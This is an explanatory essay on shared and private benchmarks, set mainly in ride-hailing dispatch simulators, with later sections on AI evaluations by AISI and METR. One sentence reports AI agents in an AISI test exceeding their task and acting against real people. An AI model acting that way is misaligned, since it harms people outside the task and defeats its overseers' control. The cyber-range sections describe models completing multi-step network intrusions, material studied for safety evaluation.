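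The evidence is stronger for two narrower benefits. Scores became comparable because everyone was tested on the same proteins, documents or crystals. Outsiders could also expose weak claims, as with RNA prediction, a decade of search papers and the elaborate traffic controllers. These benefits don't depend on what caused the field's overall progress, because the shared test provided the measurements.

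Ride-hailing benchmarks could offer both, but they lack the independent source of answers that CASP and TREC have. CASP checks predictions against laboratory measurements, and TREC uses human judgments. In a taxi benchmark, the simulator runs the test and also produces the answer. Hidden trips would stop teams from tuning to the test, but they would not correct a simulator that leaves out congestion.

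## Where shared benchmarks mislead

Suppose Lyon and Osaka compare their rules in one open simulator, with the same riders, seeds and scoring code, and Lyon's rule wins. It may still not be the better rule in a city. RL researchers have used shared benchmarks for more than a decade and have found several ways in which the scores can mislead.

### Solving the simulator or standing in for the street

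Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, argue that RL researchers use simulators for two purposes and often don't state which. Some want to solve the simulator, which means finding the best possible policy for it, as an engineer with a simulation of a planned wastewater plant might. Others use the simulator as a proxy for a real system, in which the algorithm will have to learn while it works. A real system exists only once, nobody can rewind it, and mistakes during learning have consequences.

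In a simulator, researchers can run many copies at once or restart from any moment. A method that depends on this can score well on a benchmark and still be unsuitable for learning on the street. Vandergrift and colleagues discuss four ways in which confusing the two settings misleads people, three of them with an experiment.

Vandergrift and colleagues first tested the effect of parallel simulator copies. They used PQN, a recent RL method known for its speed, which can learn from up to 1,024 copies at once. They ran it on a simplified version of the Atari game Asterix for five million steps with 30 seeds. PQN learned quickly with 128 copies, the default, but did worse when they changed only the number of copies to one. They could fix this by letting PQN collect 4,096 steps of experience before each update, as many as the 128 copies had supplied together, but it was still much slower than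 with parallel copies. A dispatch method that makes one decision a minute would take nearly three days to collect 4,096 steps in a single city, compared with 32 minutes if 128 copies of the city existed.

The opposite mistake is to ignore what a simulator can do, such as restart from a chosen position, when the only goal is to solve it. Vandergrift and colleagues trained PPO with and without such resets on MountainCar, where a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. In the version with them, a reset came due every 500 steps, and the next attempt then started at a random point near the goal. They stopped the resets after two million steps and trained for two million more. This version learned a better policy than ordinary PPO and kept its lead after the resets ended. They chose starting points they expected to be informative, so the gain might be smaller on a problem where nobody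 knows what a good position looks like. In dispatch, a researcher could repeatedly restart the simulated evening at the minute when the theatres empty.

They offer a thought experiment about tuning. Rainbow, one of the methods in the Atari comparisons, has 25 settings. A researcher who follows its inventors' tuning procedure in a new game runs a million steps for each value of each sensitive setting, keeps the best values and discards the other runs. At one decision a minute, each run would take a taxi fleet almost two years, and real riders would suffer from every bad setting. The final benchmark score doesn't account for the time spent on tuning or the harm to riders.

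In their last experiment, Vandergrift and colleagues compared two ways to measure an RL method's performance. Most RL papers pause training at intervals, freeze the policy and score it in separate test runs, usually without the random actions that the method uses to explore. The alternative is the online return, the reward that the method collects while it is learning. They tested SAC on a simulated running robot (five million steps, 30 seeds) and DQN on a simplified version of the game Breakout (four million steps, 50 seeds). The test runs gave higher and smoother curves, although the gap was "not that big".

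The choice of measure matters more in another of their examples, in which they trained PPO for 50 million steps with 20 seeds. Its online return collapsed during training, but the best policy they had saved along the way still performed well. PPO therefore succeeded if the goal is to solve the simulator, but failed if the system has to keep learning.

These experiments use only one or two simple tasks each, and the paper plots the differences without stating their size. But the argument doesn't depend much on the size, because better programming cannot produce a second Manhattan.

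One objection is that a paper's purpose is usually clear from its context. Vandergrift and colleagues offer Dreamer, a DeepMind method that plays Minecraft, as a counterexample. Dreamer learns its own model of the game, though it could plan with the game itself if the goal were only to solve Minecraft. Its inventors also suggest that such methods could help robots learn in the real world. But Dreamer trains on 64 copies of the game, which seems to fit the goal of solving Minecraft better.

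Vandergrift and colleagues leave aside a third use, in which a company trains a policy in a realistic simulator and then deploys it. Much dispatch research seems to fit this description. The RL methods in RideGym, for instance, finish training before the test evening. Parallel copies and resets are legitimate in this case, and the main concern is whether the simulator resembles the city. Vandergrift and colleagues' proposal that authors declare their purpose and keep to its limits would still help. A dispatch benchmark could rank policies trained in advance separately from methods that learn during the scored period.

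### One name for many Atari tests

Researchers who use the same benchmark can still run different tests. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) described how this happened with the Atari games. Hundreds of papers had used the games by then, with many different procedures, and researchers often compared their scores with published ones without checking that the procedures matched. Rerunning old methods on 60 games takes a lot of computation, so it is tempting to copy their scores from earlier papers.

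The table lists some of the choices that still vary, according to Machado and colleagues and two later papers, one by Castro and the other *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025).

| Choice | Versions in use |
|---|---|
| End of a training game | When the player loses the last life, or any life |
| Available moves | All 18 joystick actions, or only those that differ in that game |
| Length of training | 400,000, 4 million, 40 million, 100 million or 200 million frames |
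| Randomness | Up to 30 idle moves at the start, or "sticky" actions throughout |
| Reported score | Average of the last evaluations, or the best saved version, tested again |

These few options combine into 80 tests. Training lasts from just under two hours of play to about 38 days, and Castro cites research in which the ranking of methods depended heavily on the length of training. The units also cause confusion, because methods usually choose one action for every four frames, so 200 million frames are 50 million decisions.

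The original Atari console had no source of random numbers, so the same joystick moves always lead to the same result. A program can therefore get a high score by memorising a sequence of moves, without reacting to the screen. To counter this, the DQN researchers added a random number of idle moves at the start of each game. Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions, where the console sometimes ignores the new move and repeats the previous one. The probability of a repeat is now 25% by default.

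Machado and colleagues also recommended ending training games only when the game is over. Seven years later, Castro compared the defaults in four popular software libraries. Gymnasium and Dopamine followed this recommendation, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 ended the game whenever the player lost a life. In Castro's tests with DQN, this setting had a large effect on performance. Two researchers using libraries with different defaults will therefore get different scores for the same method. Library defaults seem to influence practice more than published advice does.

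New testing procedures keep appearing, sometimes for good reasons. *AtariBench* (2026), a test for AI models that handle both images and text, stops every game after 30 seconds. Under the old rule, the length of a game depended on the model's strategy, and scores varied much more from run to run. But the new scores can't be compared with those from whole games.

### From the formal problem to the program

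Castro blames part of this confusion on a gap between the mathematics of RL and the programs that researchers run. Mathematically, an RL problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the starting states, a rule for rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action. Each state has to contain everything that matters for what happens next. The method looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

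r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Papers define their methods in these terms, then test them on a program, usually without spelling out which part of the program corresponds to which part of the mathematics.

A single picture of the Atari game Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so it can't be the full state. The usual Atari software therefore gives the method four pictures at a time, each merged from two neighbouring frames, and repeats each action for four frames. Castro varied the number of stacked pictures and repeated frames for DQN on five games, with five seeds, and found that both could greatly affect performance. The software also clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so a prize of 1,000 points counts the same as a prize of one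 point.

The discount factor γ creates another mismatch, because researchers train methods on discounted rewards but report undiscounted scores. In the Manhattan test, Zhao and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and let each method make 60 decisions, so a reward in the last minute counts 0.55 times as much as the same reward in the first. The reported service rate counts every rider equally. Two teams that train with different discount factors are therefore optimizing different objectives, neither of which is the published score.

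Castro recommends that authors state how the program maps onto the formal problem, give the discount factors for training and scoring, justify the length of the experiment, and tune on games other than those they report. He also wants them to analyse each game separately instead of relying on an average. He still defends the Atari games as a benchmark because researchers know them well, the games vary a lot, and professional designers made them for human players.

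A private simulator involves just as many hidden choices. Castro could list the choices in Atari and measure their effects because the software was open. Nobody outside a company can do this for its dispatch simulator.

### Tuning to one game or one city

If researchers train and test a method in the same environment, it can learn a shortcut that works nowhere else. In the standard version of Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so its position reveals where the ball is. Earlier research had shown that RL methods learn to rely on the opponent's paddle. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested how common such shortcuts are. The games' source code is not public, so they changed the games by editing the console's memory while it ran. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball flies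 towards the player. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one changed version all the cars stand still.

In one paper, researchers ran methods trained on the standard games on about 30 variants of 17 games, most of them easier than the original. Every method did significantly worse overall. SCoBots, which works from a list of the objects on the screen, dropped the least, by about 20%. In a separate study, 128 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variant for 15 minutes each. They adapted far better than the programs. The paper's title overstates its results, since one method, IMPALA, still beat the human reference score on average in the variants. But a score on the standard games clearly doesn't show whether a method has learned the game or a quirk of its programming.

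Dispatch methods could similarly adapt too closely to New York. In their study of robotaxi research, Li and colleagues found that researchers used its road network more than any other. At least four open ride-hailing simulators (pyhailing, EV-Sim, RideGym and OpenHail) have also used its trip records. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage and compare the records to ImageNet, the image collection that helped drive progress in computer vision. A shared data set makes methods easier to compare, but a method trained only on Manhattan trips may have learned where Manhattan's riders go, and would have to be retrained for a city with several centres and long trips between them.

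Scoring on a later day, as the Manhattan test does, doesn't prevent this, because the city and the fleet size stay the same. The ranking can also change with the time of day. With proportional noise, Assignment-Net was the clear winner in the evening but came last of the five RL methods between ten and eleven in the morning, with 95.8% of requests served. The morning gaps are small, since the best method served 97.5%, but a benchmark with only one of these hours would have a different winner depending on which hour it used.

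Blüml and colleagues want researchers to test methods on variants that they did not train on. The organisers of a dispatch benchmark could hold back a second city, a different fleet size or a day with unusual demand. Li and colleagues already recommend testing several fleet sizes, partly because this shows where an algorithm works best. Such tests are easy to run in a simulator that is already open, and a method that keeps its rank in all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one scenario.

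### Eight simulators for one problem

A shared benchmark also needs people to use it. The OpenHail paper by Schettini and colleagues compares eight open simulators for ride-hailing and similar services. The table uses their comparison and adds a report by Li and colleagues that AMoDeus supports electric fleets.

| Simulator | What an algorithm can control | Batteries and charging | Gym-style commands |
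|---|---|---|---|
| AMoDeus (2018) | Dispatching of robotaxis | In some versions | No |
| MaaSSim (2022) | Choices of travellers, drivers and the platform | Not reported | No |
| FleetPy (2022) | Matching, rebalancing, charging | Yes | Only for dispatching between zones |
| pyhailing (2022) | Matching, rebalancing | No | Yes |
| RidePy (2024) | Dispatching, including shared rides | Not reported | No |
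| EV-Sim (2024) | Matching, charging | Yes | No |
| RideGym (2026) | Matching, including shared rides | No | Yes |
| OpenHail (2026) | Matching, rebalancing, charging, timing of decisions | Yes, with queues | Yes |

Most of the differences between the eight simulators have a reason. MaaSSim is for studying how drivers and travellers react to a platform, which researchers can't do in OpenHail, and they can't test a charging plan in RideGym. But a researcher with a plain matching rule could test it in almost any of the eight, and the score would mean little in the other seven.

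Researchers do not seem to be moving results from one simulator to another. Zhao and colleagues wrote new versions of their nine baselines for RideGym and ran them only there. Schettini and colleagues built OpenHail on pyhailing and kept much of its logic for trips and cars, but they haven't published how much OpenHail's baselines earn, so readers can't check whether a rule that did well in pyhailing also does well in OpenHail. Of the 16 simulators the two groups name in their comparisons, only RideGym, MaaSSim and FleetPy appear in both.

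A common set of commands doesn't remove the need to rewrite a method when moving it between benchmarks. RideGym takes a list of requests for each car, while OpenHail takes a car for each waiting request and an instruction for where every car should go next. LibSignal's converter solved this problem for traffic lights, but neither ride-hailing paper describes anything similar.

Having many simulators could become an advantage if someone compared dispatch rules across them. A rule that beats greedy dispatch in RideGym, FleetPy and AMoDeus would be a safer choice than one that beats it by a wider margin in RideGym alone, because the three simulators make different assumptions. An easy first step would be to run greedy dispatch and one or two other simple rules on the same trips in each simulator and check whether the rules rank in the same order.

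### Data and software that disappear

A shared benchmark is usable only while its data are available. DiDi's contest page no longer offers its trip records from Shenzhen, so a team without an old copy can't rerun the papers that used them, even if those papers recorded their exact software versions. The team also can't test a new method on the same trips to compare it with the published scores.

New York's records have lasted much better, though they have lost detail. The city has published taxi trips since 2009 and ride-hailing trips since 2019, but the current files leave out the exact pick-up and drop-off coordinates. An older set, with trips up to 2013, includes them. Researchers can still get this set because a university archive, the Illinois Data Bank, kept it. Other researchers have published the scripts that clean it. A similar archive would have saved the Shenzhen data if DiDi's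 terms had allowed it.

Anyone may repair an open simulator, but it can still fall out of use if nobody volunteers to maintain it. In their 2023 review of driving simulators, Li, Yuan and colleagues counted a simulator as abandoned if its developers hadn't maintained it for more than a year. Of the three open traffic-flow simulators they listed (SUMO, Flow and CityFlow), only SUMO was still maintained, although many signal-control researchers relied on CityFlow. Microsoft's AirSim and LG's SVL were also on the list of abandoned programs, so a large company's backing didn't guarantee upkeep.

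A benchmark can also go out of date while it is still available, as Google's engineers complained about the old public chip designs. Organisers can then rerun the old methods on new data, as SMART's developers did for text search.

### What the simulators leave out

Everyone who uses the same simulator shares its mistakes. Both RideGym and OpenHail, for example, leave out congestion. Zhao and colleagues omitted it for simplicity and to match most existing work, so their cars average 35 km/h even in the evening rush hour.

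Li and colleagues found the same assumption in most robotaxi research. The usual justification is that the fleet is too small to affect traffic. That is reasonable for a thousand cars, but less so for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace a large share of a city's private cars. Even a small fleet is slowed by traffic from other cars, so a rule that sends its cars across town for slightly better matches would look better in RideGym than on crowded streets.

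Because RideGym's code is open, others can add the congestion it leaves out. Zhao and colleagues suggest connecting it to SUMO. Researchers can also check whether a ranking from RideGym holds up on busy roads by using AMoDeus, which includes congestion because it runs on MATSim. They would need to report both results, since people who can choose between congested and uncongested roads may pick whichever suits their method.

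Comparisons with field data are the best protection against a shared mistake, and some can be made without a taxi company's help. Trip records typically include the distance and the start and end times, so anyone can calculate how fast the cars drove at each hour. RideGym's cars would cover 5 kilometres in less than nine minutes, even if a recorded trip of that length took 25. Zhao and colleagues tested their simulator by running known methods in it, and Schettini and colleagues checked that their program follows its own rules, for example in charging queues. These tests of the software are useful but don't show whether the simulated city behaves like the real one.

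Even if the simulator matched the recorded travel times, only a live test could show whether its best dispatch rule is also the best on the street.

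## Environments that have to stay private

Only the company that runs the taxis can do such a live test, and it may be unable to publish its simulator. Some environments stay private out of habit or lack of time, but releasing others would do damage. In those cases outsiders can still check part of the work, and how much they can check depends on the arrangement.

### What release would cost

Releasing a simulator can reveal a company's product, as releasing DiDi's would reveal much of its dispatcher. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar argument about its safety work in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it can't share everything relevant to that work because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power.

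Deleting passengers' names from a trip log isn't enough to protect their privacy, because anyone who knows that a neighbour took a taxi from their street at 7:40 on a Tuesday could find the trip and see where it went. Publishing only zones instead of exact locations, as New York does, makes this harder.

Publishing a test for AI models can make its scores misleading. Language models learn from text, much of it from the web, so a later model's training data may include the questions and answers. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions and has also memorised the answers to a random half of them. It will score 70%, because it gets all of the memorised half right and 40% of the rest. A better model that can solve 50% but has seen none of the answers will rank below it.

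Such a leak is hard to prove from scores alone. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the OpenAI model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, but 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. Leaked answers would produce a drop like this, but so would harder questions. The test was rebuilt because it no longer separated strong models, which is a different problem from leakage. A secret test can also leak during use, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the questions there.

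Publishing tests of dangerous abilities carries a further risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and lets AI models try to break into them. If such a network were public, attackers could practise on it. The institute's own testing has also gone wrong. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents with internet access had gone beyond their task and acted against real people during a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. Everyone who downloaded a public version would need similar precautions.

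### Publishing the data without the simulator

Chip makers carve tiny holes into silicon with a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Simulating this particle by particle takes a lot of computing, so *NEMSim* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict the result. The particle simulator came out of research with industry, and confidentiality restrictions prevent the researchers from releasing it. They plan to publish nearly everything else needed to repeat their comparison.

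The simulator ran 500 times, each time with a different combination of 14 settings, such as the flow and energy of the particles. Every run starts from the same shape and records how that shape changes in 100 steps over ten simulated seconds. A method under test gets the starting shape and the settings and must predict all 100 steps, building each on its own previous prediction. Its score is the average error against the simulator's output.

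The planned package contains all 500 runs with their settings, the lists that assign each run to training, validation or testing, the scoring code, and the code and settings for NEMSim and the methods it was compared with. The data were too large to attach to the paper, so outsiders can't check the scores until the package appears.

With the package, outsiders could recompute the main result, in which NEMSim had an average error of 0.0134 on unseen combinations of settings and the best rival, DeepONet, had 0.0365. They could also tune DeepONet more thoroughly. Because the main results give one figure per method, they could retrain each method with several seeds to see how much the scores vary.

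Outsiders could also test the researchers' choices. In one experiment, the methods train only on the first half of each run and then have to predict whole runs. But the researchers used complete validation runs to decide which saved version of each method to keep. Anyone with the data could repeat the experiment using only the first half of each validation run for that decision.

Yu and colleagues drew the 500 combinations of settings with a standard sampling method and published the ranges and the seed. Others can therefore regenerate the list and check whether any inconvenient runs were left out of the release.

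None of this would show whether the simulator is right. A mistake like the sorting error in Plasmode would affect all 500 runs, and the method that best reproduced the mistake would win. Yu and colleagues describe the simulated physics in detail and warn readers not to treat the output as experimental truth, but outsiders can't check that the code matches the description.

Outsiders can't simulate new combinations of settings or rerun any of the 500. Even the researchers can't reproduce the runs exactly, because they did not keep the seeds for the individual particles. Each combination was run only once, so the data don't directly show how much two runs with the same settings would differ, and nobody can tell how small an error a method could reach.

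The secrecy affects NEMSim's result more than its rivals'. NEMSim has a built-in list of 37 kinds of surface event, which Yu and colleagues compiled from the rules and numbers in their simulator, so it starts with inside knowledge of the program that produces the answers. They tested the effect of this by giving two rivals the same information as an extra input. In the experiment with the most unfamiliar settings, the better of the two had an error of 0.1165, against 0.0511 for NEMSim, so inside knowledge alone doesn't explain the lead.

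Randomly changing the rates in the list by up to 30% raised NEMSim's error to 0.0944, still lower than the rivals'. Nobody knows the exact rules of a real etching machine, so the lead would probably be smaller there, and the released data can't show by how much.

This kind of release works better for testing predictions than for testing decisions. The settings in these runs never change, so a recording contains everything a method has to predict. But a dispatch rule changes what happens next. If it sends car 12 to Harlem, car 12 won't be at Penn Station five minutes later. A recording of an evening under DiDi's rule doesn't show what would have happened under a different rule, so outsiders would still need a simulator to test one.

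Sometimes the closed part is commercial software, like the Cadence software in the chip-placement dispute. Licence holders can score a new method with the scripts that Cheng and colleagues published, but they can't see how the software calculates timing or power. People without a licence have to trust the final timing and power figures that others report.

### One keeper, many entrants

AISI keeps its simulated networks private and runs different companies' models on them, much as the organisers of the power-grid competitions run each entry on hidden scenarios. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a network called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.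 Claude Opus 4.6 had the next-highest average, at 16 steps.

These two averages are comparable because both models had ten attempts on the same network, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per attempt. Some older models had a limit of only 10 million. Models get further with more tokens, so a fair comparison with the older ones has to use progress within the first 10 million tokens, which readers can see because AISI plots progress against tokens. AISI has also used this network to compare the best closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

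According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. Two models that each had a 45% chance per attempt would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time through luck alone, so these results don't show which model is better.

The institute then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, it had no planted weakness for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. The times and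 costs in the table come from the press coverage.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The five hours in Constantin's headline came from a single run, and the median was about three times as long. Readers can see the difference because the institute published the number of runs and the median.

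Outsiders can't rerun these tests, but the three results are comparable because the same institute ran all three models on the same network, with the same goal and with their cyber safeguards turned off. A run either reaches the goal or doesn't, so scoring it takes little judgement. The network was new and private, so OpenAI could hardly have tuned its models to it. Luck can't explain the gap between 23 successes in 23 completed runs and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two newer models succeeded every time, so their results differ only in time and cost.

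Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the institute also disclosed a mistake in the set-up. A misconfigured router let the models skip the outer part of the network, though they still had to get past the protections inside.

The comparison between the models holds if the mistake was there in every run, since GPT-5.6 Sol then had the same advantage and still failed. But the gap could be smaller on the network as designed than on the one tested, because the newer models might have got stuck in the outer part, for example. The mistake does more to weaken the claim that these models can break into a network this well protected, because part of the protection was missing. The times and costs are probably too low for the same reason.

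The institute could settle the matter by fixing the router, running all three models again and publishing the scores under a new version number.

Outsiders could not have found the router problem by reading public code, the way Karim found a problem in Plasmode, so readers depend on whoever runs the environment to look for mistakes and admit them. AISI did so, and it also disclosed other limits, which Zorz lists. Nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it, one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September 2026. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. These limits applied to all the models, so they matter less for the ranking than for conclusions about real companies.

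A private test can still become too easy. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer. Once every strong model succeeds, the test's owner has to build a harder network, and scores on the new one can't be compared with scores on the old one. Publishing details about the test also risks making it easier. The institute released a technical report on Zero Energy, and future models may have encountered its contents before they are tested on the network.

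### Examiners inside the company

Tests on a shared network can't answer questions about a company's internal work, such as how much AI is speeding up its research. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. They have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require redactions. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be independent, for instance by not owning shares in the company they evaluate.

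METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published under such limits. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

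METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that other experts might have judged differently.

An earlier round gave readers much more information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR had access to their most capable internal models. The report states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The subject probably made a difference. The pilot looked at the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions, and information about that risk reveals less to competitors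 than details of how a company speeds up its research.

Examiners with access can also compare what a company publishes with what it writes internally. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages that were missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

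*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case where the public and private versions differed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

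Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. An examiner's findings are hard to reproduce, because another examiner would need the same access and might interpret the same documents differently.

### What a reader can check

| Arrangement | What readers can check themselves | What they have to trust | Who can get a comparable score for a new method |
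|---|---|---|---|
| Published data from a secret simulator (Yu and colleagues, once released) | Scores, data splits, tuning of rivals, other measures | The simulator | Anyone |
| Public scripts for a commercial tool (Cheng and colleagues) | With a licence, every published score | How the tool calculates the scores | Anyone with a licence |
| One keeper runs every entrant (AISI) | Whether the published runs and caveats support the conclusions | The network, the runs and the scoring | Anyone whose method the keeper agrees to run |
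| Examiners inside the company (METR) | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence that remains public | The redacted evidence and the examiners' judgement | Nobody, because there is no shared test |

Published data and scripts let outsiders find errors in the scoring. With a keeper or an examiner, readers have to trust someone, but not the company that gains from a good result. An examiner can also find errors that published data don't reveal. For example, an examiner with access to DiDi's simulator could find a mistake in the code that would not show in any recording of its output.

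For dispatch, the best fit seems to be a keeper, such as a city's transport authority, that holds back a set of real trips and runs each company's rule on them in one simulator. The authority could keep the trips and rules private but publish the simulator, so that outsiders could check it for errors. Companies would have to give the authority a program it could run, which they may resist. To learn whether the winning rule also does best on the street, the authority would also need the results of the companies' live tests, and it would probably need an examiner inside each company to get them.
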